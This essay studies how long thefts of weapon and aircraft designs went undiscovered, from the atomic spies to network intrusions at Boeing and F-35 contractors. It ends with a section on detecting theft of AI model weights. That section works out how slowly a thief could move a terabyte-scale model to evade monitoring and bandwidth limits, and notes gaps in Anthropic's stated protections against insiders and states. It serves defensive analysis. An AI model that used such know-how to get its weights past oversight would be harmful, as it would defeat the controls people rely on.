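Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who sold aircraft parts, directed two Chinese military officers who hacked into American defence companies. He told them whom to target, chose files from the lists they sent him and translated some of what they stole. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems* announced his guilty plea in March 2016. He admitted to a conspiracy that ran from October 2008 to March 2014. The group took files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport, and on the F-22 and F-35.

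The plea gives the date the conspiracy began, but the first theft may have come later. The best early evidence of access to Boeing is from January 2010, when the hackers emailed Su long lists of C-17 files. The Washington Times (2014) quotes an FBI agent's statement that one list matched the folders on Boeing's systems "in extensive detail". Sciutto (2019) writes in *The Shadow War* that the group had free access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion. If those three years are counted from January 2010, the discovery came around the beginning of 2013.

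The FBI was less certain at that point than Sciutto's account implies. One of its agents had been working on the case since autumn 2012. In a mid-2013 affidavit, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit C to Defendant's Motion for Bail Pending Appeal* (2017), the agent still called it a "possible compromise" of the C-17. The affidavit cited a magazine's suggestion that China had based a new transport aircraft on plans from a spy at Boeing, and focused on an engineer who helped run the company's computers. The agent reasoned that someone would need detailed knowledge of the network to remove so much data without alerting the security staff. Prosecutors never charged the engineer with passing on the C-17 design.

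Canadian police arrested Su in the summer of 2014 at the request of the United States, which by then had the emails. The theft went undiscovered for about three years if the evidence of early 2013 was enough to establish it, and for up to four and a half if the FBI only suspected a theft until shortly before the arrest. SC Magazine's *The long and winding road* reports that Boeing denied anyone had successfully compromised its networks, which makes the question harder to settle.

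The number of stolen files is also in doubt. Sciutto reports that the group claimed to have stolen about 630,000 files on the C-17, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) cites a claim of 85,000. Both figures come from the hackers' boasts to one another or to their customers, and the hackers had a financial incentive to exaggerate.

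In 2016 an intruder broke into a small Australian defence contractor that held data on the F-35. Morris (2017) reports that the intruder had access for at least three months, and that the company had weak security and one person looking after all its computers. The period was far shorter than the three years at Boeing, which had a large security staff. This suggests that the size of the security department is a poor predictor of the delay, though two cases cannot show that small companies notice sooner.

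Lockheed reported a much better outcome in May 2011, when it announced that its security team had detected an attack "almost immediately" and kept the intruders from taking any customer, program or employee data (Lockheed Martin, 2011). If this is right, there was no theft and so no discovery lag. The claim comes from the company, which had wrongly dismissed the reports of 2009, and its success against this attack does not show whether it missed others. Still, the case is good evidence that network monitoring can detect intruders while they are trying to reach the files, which no counterespionage service managed in the earlier cases of stolen paper.

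### How long intruders stay

A handful of famous cases cannot establish a typical delay. The longest-running figures come from Mandiant, which since 2010 has published statistics on the break-ins it investigates. They measure dwell time, from entry to detection. The median is the middle value when the cases are put in order, so half the intruders stayed longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the whole series, from which these years are taken:

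| Year | Median dwell time | Victims who first heard from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 94% |
| 2014 | 205 days | 69% |
| 2017 | 101 days | 38% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 41% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 63% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 48% |

Compared with the 2011 median, the F-35 contractors do not seem to have been unusually slow to discover intrusions. A lag of several months to two years, or BAE's reported 18 months, was normal for the time. Boeing's lag of three years was well above the median even then.

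Dwell time is a rough substitute for the discovery lag. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, so most of the cases behind the 14-day median are not known thefts. When data was stolen, the lag is shorter than the dwell time if the intruder waited before copying anything. It can also be longer, because a company may find an intruder months before it has proof that the intruder took files.

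In 2025, 52% of victims detected the intrusion themselves, 34% heard of it from an outsider such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attacker. The last group consists mostly of extortion victims, and someone who steals a design for a government does not demand a ransom. Without that group, about 60% of victims detected the intrusion themselves and 40% learned of it from an outsider. Victims who detected the intrusion themselves took a median of 9 days to do so, while those warned by an outsider found out after a median of 25 days.

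These percentages cover every kind of break-in, but spies are harder to catch than most intruders. Mandiant puts the median time to detection for espionage cases in 2025 at 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median. The median was also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained remote computing jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Some of them stayed for more than a year.

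### Why the falling median says little about spies

Much of the drop from 416 days to 14 could have come from a change in the kinds of break-in that Mandiant investigates, even if spies are caught no faster than before.

Suppose a security firm investigates ten break-ins in one year. Six are espionage, and each lasts 200 days before the victim notices. Four are ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up the victim's files and demand payment, and each lasts 5 days. In order, the dwell times are

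5, 5, 5, 5, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, so it is 200 days. Some years later the firm again investigates six espionage cases at 200 days each, along with fourteen ransomware attacks at 5 days each. The tenth and eleventh of the twenty values are both 5, so the median is 5 days. It has fallen by 97.5%, even though the spies stayed hidden for as long as before.

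The same thing happens, less abruptly, when dwell times vary within each group. Let w be the share of espionage cases, E(t) the proportion of espionage cases that victims detect within t days, and R(t) the proportion for all other cases. The overall median is the number of days m for which

w × E(m) + (1 − w) × R(m) = ½

If victims catch other intruders faster than they catch spies, m falls whenever w falls, even if E and R stay the same. An average would also fall, by about half in the invented example.

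There is a sign of this in Mandiant's figures. Between 2020 and 2022, the median dwell time fell from 24 days to 16, and the share of victims who detected the intruder themselves fell from 59% to 37%. That share should have risen if companies had been getting better at watching their own networks. More ransom notes would explain both changes, because a note ends the dwell time quickly and counts as notification by an outsider. Faster warnings from police and security companies would also explain them, and both causes may have contributed.

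Ransomware cannot fully explain today's low median. It accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, far below the 70% in the example, and all financially motivated crime together made up 30%. Other break-ins that victims notice quickly must also be lowering the median. Over 60% of the 2025 cases were discovered within 30 days, while 6% went undiscovered for more than a year, down from 19% in 2018. These percentages have the same weakness as the median, since adding quick cases shrinks the share of slow ones.

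The small rise between 2024 and 2025 presents the same problem. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-term espionage and the North Korean workers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. More slow cases would raise the median even if victims were just as alert as before. Kutscher (2026), a vice president of the firm, says in a summary titled *M-Trends 2026* that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences, which would be a real deterioration. The overall median cannot separate the two explanations.

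Ransomware was rare in 2011. If most of Mandiant's cases that year were espionage, it is fairer to compare the 416 days with the later figure for espionage alone, 122 days. Victims would then be catching spies about three times as fast as in 2011, a large gain but far less than thirtyfold. Even this comparison is tentative, because Mandiant's clients changed over the fourteen years between the two figures and neither figure includes intrusions that nobody has found.

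### BRICKSTORM and the ninety-day log

Espionage intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, the stealthy malware mentioned at the start, had an average dwell time of 393 days, much longer than the 2025 median and close to the 2011 median for all cases. Averages and medians are not directly comparable, because a few extreme cases can raise an average a great deal. If nine intrusions last 100 days and a tenth lasts 3,000, the median is 100 days but the average is 390. However, nothing suggests that a single long intrusion skewed the BRICKSTORM average in this way, and the cases show that some spies in the 2020s could stay hidden for as long as those who stole from the F-35 contractors.

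The intruders managed this by choosing machines that nobody was monitoring. Most companies run software that detects suspicious programs on their laptops and servers, but they usually cannot install it on routers, remote-access gateways, or the systems that run many virtual computers on one physical machine. BRICKSTORM runs on such network devices. It works in memory, leaves few files behind, and according to Kutscher routinely survives both restarts and the victim's attempts to remove it. From such a device, an intruder can collect passwords as they pass through.

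Attackers who control the system that runs a company's virtual computers can also copy a computer's entire virtual disk without logging in to that computer, so the security software on it has nothing to detect. Mandiant describes attackers using this method to take databases of user accounts, and it would work equally well on a disk of design drawings.

Long intrusions also outlast the 90 days for which victims usually keep logs. If a victim discovers an intruder on day 393, its oldest log entry dates from about day 303, so the log is missing more than three-quarters of the intrusion. Espionage intrusions in 2025 lasted a median of 122 days before discovery, so more than half outlasted a 90-day log. In a typical case, the log was missing the first month, which includes the intruder's entry and possibly the first theft.

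Keeping logs for longer would help, but it requires more storage and works only for machines that produce useful logs. Some intruders also delete the logs or change the recorded times of their actions. Mandiant advises companies to send copies immediately to a separate central store, where an intruder on the original machine cannot erase them, and to set an alarm for any machine that stops sending them.

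The F-35 investigators had trouble identifying the stolen data because the intruders had encrypted it. A company with a BRICKSTORM intrusion may have no record of the transfers. Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the intruders took everything they could access, and tell its customers so.

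## What the discovered cases leave out

The table lists the main cases so far, in order of first theft. It omits the B-29, because the United States always knew that the Soviet Union had the aircraft.

| Theft | First theft | Sound knowledge | Lag | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | about 8 years | Soviet telegrams |
| Rosenberg | 1942 | 1950 | about 8 years | telegrams and a confession |
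| Nunn May | 1942 | 1945 | about 3 years | defector |
| Hall | October 1944 | January 1950 | 5 years 3 months | Soviet telegrams |
| Greenglass | late 1944 | June 1950 | about 5½ years | telegrams and confessions |
| Norwood | 1945 or earlier | 1966 | 21 years or more | MI5 investigation |
| Gerhardt | 1964 | 1981 | 17 years | Vetrov's papers (probably) |
| Rotsch | 1967 | 1981 | 14 years | Vetrov's papers |
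| Bourdiol | 1973 | 1981 | 8 years | Vetrov's papers |
| Bell | 1978 | 1981 | about 3 years | CIA source in Polish intelligence |
| Tolkachev | 1978 | 1985 | about 7 years | former CIA officer |
| W88 warhead | 1984–88 | 1995 | 7–11 years | document from an informant |
| Peter Lee | January 1985 | December 1997 | about 13 years | FBI investigation and confession |
| Chung | 1985 | 2006 | 21 years | investigation of another man |
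| F-35 contractors | 2006 or 2007 | 2007 or 2008 | a few months to 2 years | not disclosed |
| BAE | about end of 2007 | 2009 | about 18 months | not disclosed |
| Boeing C-17 | January 2010 | 2013 or 2014 | 3–4½ years | FBI investigation |

The median lag is about eight years, but that figure is uncertain even for these cases, because the seventeen rows come from only about twelve separate discoveries. One codebreaking project exposed four of the spies, and one KGB officer's papers exposed three more.

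A bigger problem is that the table includes only thefts that were discovered and then made public. It leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed and thefts that a company stopped within an hour and never mentioned. Whether we can infer anything about other thefts from the eight-year figure depends on how these cases came to be known.

### Thefts that nobody has had time to discover

Suppose someone copied a design in 2016 and the victim will find out in 2040. Any list drawn up today omits that theft but includes one from the same year that the victim noticed in 2018. Statisticians call this right truncation. It makes discovery look faster than it is, especially for recent thefts.

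The size of the effect is easy to work out if an undiscovered theft has the same chance of coming to light every year, however old it is. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. With a true mean of μ years, and T years between the theft and the date of the study,

share discovered so far = 1 − e^(−T/μ)

mean lag of the discovered cases = μ − T / (e^(T/μ) − 1)

If the true mean is 20 years and only thefts up to 10 years old at discovery can be seen, historians see 39% of them, with a mean lag of about 4.6 years. That is less than a quarter of the true figure. The same true mean gives very different results for thefts of different ages:

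| Year of theft | Years to 2026 | Share discovered | Mean lag of discovered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 80 | 98% | 18.5 years |
| 1986 | 40 | 86% | 13.7 years |
| 2006 | 20 | 63% | 8.4 years |
| 2016 | 10 | 39% | 4.6 years |

Victims in this example are no more vigilant in 2016 than in 1946, but a historian who averaged the known cases would report that the time to discovery had fallen by three-quarters.

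Finding more cases from the same ten years would not correct the error. If the true mean were 100 years instead of 20, the mean lag of discovered cases would be 4.9 years, almost the same as 4.6. As the true mean grows, the mean lag of discovered cases approaches half the length of the window. The share of thefts discovered would be 10% if the true mean were 100 years and 39% if it were 20, but the historian cannot observe that share.

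The network thefts in the first table are the most recent and have the shortest lags, but truncation can explain only part of the difference. The theft from Boeing began in January 2010, so a lag of seventeen years or more could not have appeared for it yet. A fair comparison therefore leaves out the older cases with lags that long, which are Gerhardt, Norwood and Chung. The other eleven older cases still have a median lag of seven or eight years, against one and a half to two years for the three network thefts. Three cases are too few to measure this gap well.

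Stopping a search can leave out cases that would have been discovered later, just as ending a study too early can. Benson and Warner date the formal end of the Venona project to 1980, only a year after analysts finished working on the telegram that probably describes William Weisband. If they had needed two more years, his probable appearance in the intercepted messages might have remained unknown.

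### Long thefts and short ones

Vetrov's papers showed Western services Soviet spying at roughly one moment. Such a snapshot includes mostly long-running thefts, even if brief ones are far more common.

Suppose that each year ten thefts begin that will last one year, and one begins that will last twenty. On any given day, ten of the short thefts and twenty of the long ones are under way. Someone who copies the spy service's current files that day will find thirty thefts, two-thirds of them long, although only one theft in eleven is long. Those thirty will have been running for nearly seven years on average, while the average theft lasts less than three years from start to finish.

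This is length bias, and it makes the lags in the known cases longer than those of thefts in general. It applies most clearly to Bourdiol, Rotsch and Gerhardt. It also affects the atomic spies, because analysts could read far more of the New York telegrams from 1944 than from earlier years. A source who served for years was more likely to be active in 1944 than one who helped for a month.

Victims do not necessarily notice brief thefts sooner than long ones. An engineer who copies one set of drawings and then retires will not appear in the spy service's current files, and the company may never discover the theft.

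### Quick catches that few people remember

A company that stops an employee at the gate with a bag of drawings has little reason to announce it. The police may never hear of it, and if they do, a short trial is rarely the subject of a book. Lockheed's announcement in 2011 that it had stopped an attack on its network was unusual, and the company had a reputation to repair. The record therefore leaves out the shortest delays between theft and discovery, so the famous cases overstate the typical delay.

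Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, is missing from most accounts of the atomic spies, partly for this reason. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, describes how the FBI and Army intelligence identified him years before the public heard of Fuchs, Hall or the Rosenbergs. They also watched his Soviet controller, Arthur Adams, who was living in the United States illegally. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that the FBI secretly searched Adams's New York flat in 1944 and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge had been working on the bomb only since 1943, so the lag for those notes was under two years. The first table would have a shorter median lag if it included more cases like his.

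Nobody knows how many thefts victims discovered quickly and kept secret, but including them could greatly lower the median discovery time. If there were two such thefts, each discovered within a month, for every one of the 17 cases in the table, the median for all 51 would be less than a month.

Secrecy hides slow discoveries as well as quick ones. Governments also keep a slow discovery quiet when publicity would expose a source, as the American government did with Theodore Hall for forty-five years. But historians often get the government's file once the reason for secrecy has passed, while a company that quietly dismissed an employee may never have kept a record.

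Truncation removes long lags from the record, while length bias and silence remove short ones. These effects on the median may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. The true lags are probably more spread out than those in the table, with more thefts that victims noticed at once and more that they have not noticed yet.

### "All major figures"

American officials once believed they had found nearly all the important atomic spies. On 22 August 1950, the Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the Army's codebreaking and later became NSA, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the KGB ring that had spied on the atomic project (AFSA 1950).

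The claim covered only one ring, and AFSA added in the same memorandum that several of its "lesser personalities" were still unknown, though the FBI would probably identify them. An atomic scientist code-named CHESTER, who had met Julius Rosenberg in 1944 to pay Communist Party dues, was also unidentified. AFSA listed Hall and his friend Saville Sax separately because they had dealt directly with Soviet officers. Morton Sobell was an active member of the ring but did not appear in the telegrams. By AFSA's account, the FBI caught him through the courier Harry Gold.

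The memorandum does not mention two other spies who worked on the bomb, George Koval and Oscar Seborer. The public learned about Koval in 2007 and Seborer in 2019. Counting to those dates gives lags of more than sixty years, but the FBI knew something about both men by the mid-1950s.

Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned in 1940 as an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him in 1943. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* reports that the Army sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944 to monitor radiation, a job that gave him access to most of the site. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a plutonium bomb. He sailed for France in October 1948 and never came back. Hardly anyone outside Russia had heard of him until November 2007, when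 President Putin awarded him a posthumous medal.

Accounts differ on what the US government knew about Koval. *Smithsonian Magazine* dates the FBI's inquiry to the mid-1950s and says nobody is sure what prompted it. The files fill six volumes but contain no conclusion about what Koval had done. Agents interviewed his army friend Arnold Kramish, who worked out from the interview that Koval had been a spy. *A Spy's Path* (2007), a *New York Times* report, says the government had known of his spying since he fled and kept it secret. That is hard to reconcile with an inquiry that began years later. It also fits poorly with The Times of Israel's *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*, which reports that the FBI was concentrating on the American Communist Party and missed his escape.

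Koval's lag is therefore about four years if the newspaper is right. If the FBI had only suspicions in the 1950s, as its files suggest, the United States may not have known for certain until Russians began to publish his story in this century, nearly sixty years after he reached Oak Ridge. The evidence for his importance is also Russian. The defence ministry's newspaper credited him with the recipe for the first Soviet bomb's initiator, but in the course of celebrating his medal.

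Seborer's dates are much clearer. He was an Army technician at Oak Ridge and then, from 1944 to 1946, at Los Alamos. After the war he worked on sonar and harbour equipment for the US Navy. Security officers there worried about his communist connections, and in 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him, but the security reviews found no sign of espionage. He left the country in July 1951 with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother, and they settled in the Soviet bloc.

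The FBI learned about Oscar Seborer from Jack Childs, an informant inside the Communist Party. In November 1954 Childs overheard a Canadian communist ask Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for a Soviet trading company, how to spell "Seborer". In September 1955 Needleman told Childs that Oscar had been "in New Mexico—you know what I mean", and the FBI confirmed the conversation through a microphone in Needleman's office. That November Needleman wrote four names on a piece of paper, added "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb" beside Oscar's, and then burned the paper.

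The FBI treated these statements as Needleman's admission of guilt, and Los Alamos National Laboratory also dates the discovery of Seborer to 1955. The lag was about ten or eleven years, depending on whether he began passing material in 1944 or 1945. That is longer than for the other known Los Alamos spies but well within the range of the first table. Most of the delay before the case became public in 2019 was due to secrecy. Agents could not question Seborer's acquaintances freely without making Needleman suspect Childs, who remained one of the FBI's best sources for decades. The bureau released the relevant pages in 2011 among tens of thousands of others, and Klehr and Haynes found them.

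How much Seborer gave away is uncertain. A 1947 KGB message described his group as hardly used, but the Soviet Union awarded him a medal in 1964, and he believed the United States would execute him if he returned. Klehr and Haynes suspect that he first passed information to the GRU. Adams was a GRU officer, and the Oak Ridge notes in his flat could have come from either Seborer or Koval. If they did, the FBI knew of one of these thefts in 1944 but did not know the thief's name for at least another ten years.

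The memorandum could not have identified either man from the telegrams, because analysts never decrypted the KGB message about Seborer's group and Koval belonged to a different service, the GRU. John Earl Haynes told *Smithsonian Magazine* that before Koval's exposure, historians "knew next to nothing" about the extent of GRU spying on the Manhattan Project.

The telegrams also mentioned many people who had not been identified. In their 1999 book on Venona, Haynes and Klehr counted 349 Americans and US residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, of whom 178, just over half, were known only by a cover name. The number of unidentified people is probably somewhat smaller, because the KGB sometimes changed a source's cover name and historians have since identified a few more. Even so, officials who were confident that they had the major figures could not identify about half of these people.

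Researchers can also count spies who never existed. In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers published memoirs describing an unidentified Los Alamos source called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly known as a spy. Some historians were therefore right that there was a fourth spy at Los Alamos, but their reason for believing it was wrong.

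### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

With two independent lists drawn from the same group of spies, researchers can estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one list, from intercepted messages, has 60 spies, and another, from defectors, has 40. Twelve names are on both. The intercepted messages therefore revealed 12 of the 40 spies whom the defectors named, or 30%. If the messages revealed 30% of all spies, the total is 60 divided by 0.3, or 200. In general,

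estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names on both. The two lists contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12), so 112 spies are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is small. It could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance instead of 12, and the estimated total would then have been 300 or 150.

The method also requires that being on one list does not make a spy more likely to be on the other. Busy spies send more messages and meet more of the officers who might defect, so they tend to appear on both. Suppose that of 200 spies, 100 are busy and 100 are obscure. The messages reveal 50 busy spies and 10 obscure ones, while the defectors name 35 busy spies and 5 obscure ones. The lists still have 60 and 40 names, but the expected overlap is now 18, nearly all of them busy spies. The formula gives 133 instead of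 200 and misses more than half of the spies on neither list.

Lists that cover different groups cause the opposite error, making the formula overestimate the total. A defector from the GRU and a set of KGB telegrams will have few names in common, even if each covers its own service almost completely. Cover names also inflate the estimate, because an analyst who does not realise that a cover name and a real name belong to the same person will undercount the overlap.

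The Los Alamos spies are a very small real example. The telegrams revealed three, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. The KGB message of 1947, made public in 2009 through notes from the KGB's archive, also named three sources who had left atomic work: Hall, Greenglass and someone code-named GODSEND, whom Klehr and Haynes identify as Seborer. Two names are on both lists, so the estimated total is 3 × 3 / 2, or 4.5. Four spies are known, so this estimate would leave almost nobody undiscovered.

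That result is not reassuring, because three names are far too few for a reliable estimate and both lists come from KGB communications. If the GRU had a source at Los Alamos whom it never transferred to the KGB, he would be on neither list, and the formula would not account for him.

### The thief's own records

A spy service's archive can include thefts that the victims never noticed. The best-known archive of industrial espionage is the database of the Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry. Stasi officers recorded every scientific and technical item they received from informants in the West, and the database survived East Germany's collapse by luck.

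Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* that the archive contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and identifies 2,968 informants. The median informant supplied only four items, but a few supplied thousands, which raised the mean to 52. The most productive informant, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. Many of these may have been published reports rather than stolen designs, since an embassy is a convenient place to collect such reports.

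These figures suggest that famous spies are unusual. Rotsch and Chung passed on material for years, while at least half of the Stasi's informants handed over four items or fewer. The yearly total grew to a peak of 15,658 in 1988, the last full year before the Berlin Wall fell, despite whatever West German companies and police had discovered by then.

Glitz and Meyersson studied whether the material helped the East German economy. They assigned each item to industries, such as electronics or chemicals, using the keywords that Stasi officers had attached to it. They then tested whether East Germany caught up more with West Germany in industries about which it had recently received more information, after allowing for its own research. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been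 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items.

The estimate depends on reconstructed East German economic statistics and on a rough sorting by keyword. Industries that received more stolen information may also have received more of other resources. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson ran the same test on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which had not received the Stasi's material, and found no effect. That makes a coincidence less likely, but it cannot rule out East German policies that favoured the industries where the Stasi was most active.

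The archive records when each stolen item arrived, a date victims usually lack, but not when the owner discovered the theft, if the owner ever did. Informants kept dropping out over the two decades, and Glitz and Meyersson could not determine why. An informant who stopped in 1979 may have retired, died or been arrested. A researcher who matched the names to West German investigations could calculate what share of informants the authorities had caught and how long it took. The result would apply only to one service, which had unusually easy access to its target and whose officers spoke the target's language.

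### A sudden search of some companies

Economists have measured the hidden share of another offence, corporate fraud, by studying companies that came under much closer scrutiny than others. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms. Its client Enron, an energy company, was at the centre of a major accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who, like journalists and investors, had reason to examine the companies' accounts closely.

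The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

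The published totals imply that auditors detected 7 cases of securities fraud among the 353 former clients (2.0%) and 14 among the 2,404 others (0.58%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.29. The same ratio for serious corrections to published accounts, which were much more common, was 0.34. The researchers combined the two measures and estimated that about a third of fraud is normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

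The scrutiny almost certainly missed some fraud, which would make the true share lower still. The assumption that the two groups were equally dishonest looks reasonable, because Andersen's clients had not been more prone to fraud before 2001 on any of eight measures. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed clearly, which would be surprising if Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest.

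The small number of cases is a greater weakness. If auditors had detected five cases among the former clients instead of seven, the estimate for that measure would have risen from 0.29 to 0.41. The cases are also alleged frauds, which companies usually settle without a court ruling on whether anyone intended to deceive.

The one-third figure should not be applied to stolen designs, because the evidence of a theft may be in another country, whereas an auditor can inspect a fraudulent company's false accounts at any time. But the method would work if some event forced a close search of certain contractors' networks and not those of similar contractors. The F-35 investigation came close, but it had no comparable group of unsearched companies, so nobody could calculate what share of breaches normally goes unnoticed.

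### What the bias cannot change

None of these methods has produced a reliable count of stolen designs, so the eight-year median cannot be generalized to all thefts. Some other conclusions hold even if the discovered cases are not typical.

Even a biased selection of cases shows that discovery can take decades. The bias can make long lags look more or less common than they are, but Chung's lag was still 21 years, however many thefts were caught quickly and never publicised. An owner who has heard nothing for ten years therefore has only weak grounds for believing that a design is safe. Suppose the owner initially puts the probability of theft at 20%, and the true mean lag is 20 years, as in the earlier example. A stolen design would have a 61% chance of remaining undiscovered for ten years, so by Bayes' theorem, ten years without a discovery would lower the owner's estimate only to 13%.

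The finding that discovery depended on outside sources also holds, in a limited form. In twelve of the fourteen cases before the network thefts, the decisive evidence came from the other side's messages, officers or documents, or from an investigation of somebody else. The exceptions were Norwood and Peter Lee, who were both uncovered by security services rather than by their employers' routine controls. This suggests that once a thief has got past the employer's controls and carried on for years, those controls are unlikely to expose the theft. The cases that emerged later fit the same pattern, since an informant exposed Seborer and the Russian government made Koval famous. None of this proves that employers rarely catch thieves, because the cases they caught quickly are the most likely to be missing.

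An outside source is useful only if officials listen. At least three people who had broken with Soviet intelligence were in the United States around the start of the Second World War: Alexander Orlov, Walter Krivitsky and Whittaker Chambers. Benson and Warner believe the three could have given the FBI fairly current information about Soviet spying if federal officials had questioned them in depth and protected them well.

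## How the removal of model weights could be noticed

Greg Chung could take drawings home among his other papers, and William Bell could photograph a report. The weights of a leading AI model may consist of a trillion numbers, too many to photograph or memorise, so a thief has to copy a very large file and get it out of the company, usually over a network. Unlike the owners of paper drawings, an AI company therefore has a chance to notice the copying or the transfer. It could detect the theft in outgoing traffic, in access logs or in the answers of the servers that run the model, or when someone opens a decoy file. If none of these reveals the theft, the company has to wait for intelligence about the thief or for the model to turn up elsewhere.

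### How long the transfer takes

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills 1 terabyte at one byte each. That is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second,

time = 8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. A thief who started after the staff went home could finish before midnight. A transfer at that speed may stand out, but the company would have to notice it and react within two hours.

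The thief can also transfer the data slowly. Mandiant's median time to detect an espionage intrusion in 2025 was 122 days. Sending the same terabyte over that period takes only about 0.76 megabits per second, less than a typical video stream. Normal variation in a busy company's traffic could easily hide it.

Going slowly has a cost, because the thief must avoid detection for longer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the defender has the same chance p of noticing the attack every day. The chance of finishing a transfer of T days unnoticed is then

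(1 − p)ᵀ

If half of all intruders last 122 days, p is about 0.57%, which gives these figures for a 1-terabyte model:

| Length of transfer | Rate needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 1,000 megabits per second | over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 93 | 99% |
| 14 days | 6.6 | 92% |
| 122 days | 0.76 | 50% |
| 200 days | 0.46 | 32% |
| 393 days | 0.24 | 11% |

The last column is too favorable to a fast thief, because a fast transfer is easier to notice than a slow one, so p would be higher. It also leaves out the time an intruder spends in the network before reaching the weights, and the 122-day figure comes only from intrusions that somebody eventually found.

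A limit on outbound data rules out the upper rows of the table. If the machines that hold the weights can send out very little, the thief has to stay for months, and each day is another chance to make a mistake that someone notices. The limit has to cover all the machines together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, or only 100 megabytes. The theft could be over before anyone had time to step in. They also note that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

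Research on compression suggests that the volume a thief has to move may be smaller than these calculations assume.

### What Anthropic says it has in place

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its bandwidth limits as "preliminary" and experimental. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect other problems. It thought it might one day have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

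Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the limits make the removal of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. A 3-terabyte model would take three times as long to move as the one in the table. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how many days a thief would need. Anthropic has also withheld parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take the company's word for how well the limits work.

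Anthropic has admitted finding errors in its monitoring and security processes while developing a later model, Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. According to the February report, they do not cover states that use newly invented methods of attack, or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. State spies and trusted employees carried out nearly all the known thefts of weapon and aircraft designs, so these gaps are serious. Other AI companies' protections may differ.

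### Access logs and decoy files

A log of who opened the weight files could expose a thief whose transfers are too slow to notice. But legitimate programs also open these files constantly, because every server that runs the model has to load the weights. In 2025, Anthropic required employees who wanted access to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expired. This should make unexplained access easier to spot among the few approved requests. The company also gathers its security logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual activity. By 2026 it required staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and its systems rejected valid passwords that came from an unapproved part of the network.

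These measures work best against an outsider with a stolen password. An engineer with a genuine task and an approved request leaves the same log entry whether or not they later take a copy home. The approver can judge whether the reason for the request is good but can't tell what happens to the file afterwards. Adolf Tolkachev's library card in Moscow had the same weakness, since his job gave him a reason to borrow the documents he photographed. An intruder who takes over a server already running the model may not need to open the stored file.

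Companies also keep copies of the weights in places that are easy to forget. Rinberg and colleagues list backup systems, shared machines used for further training, and developers' accounts that can write to outside storage. A log of the main store would show nothing unusual if the thief copied a backup.

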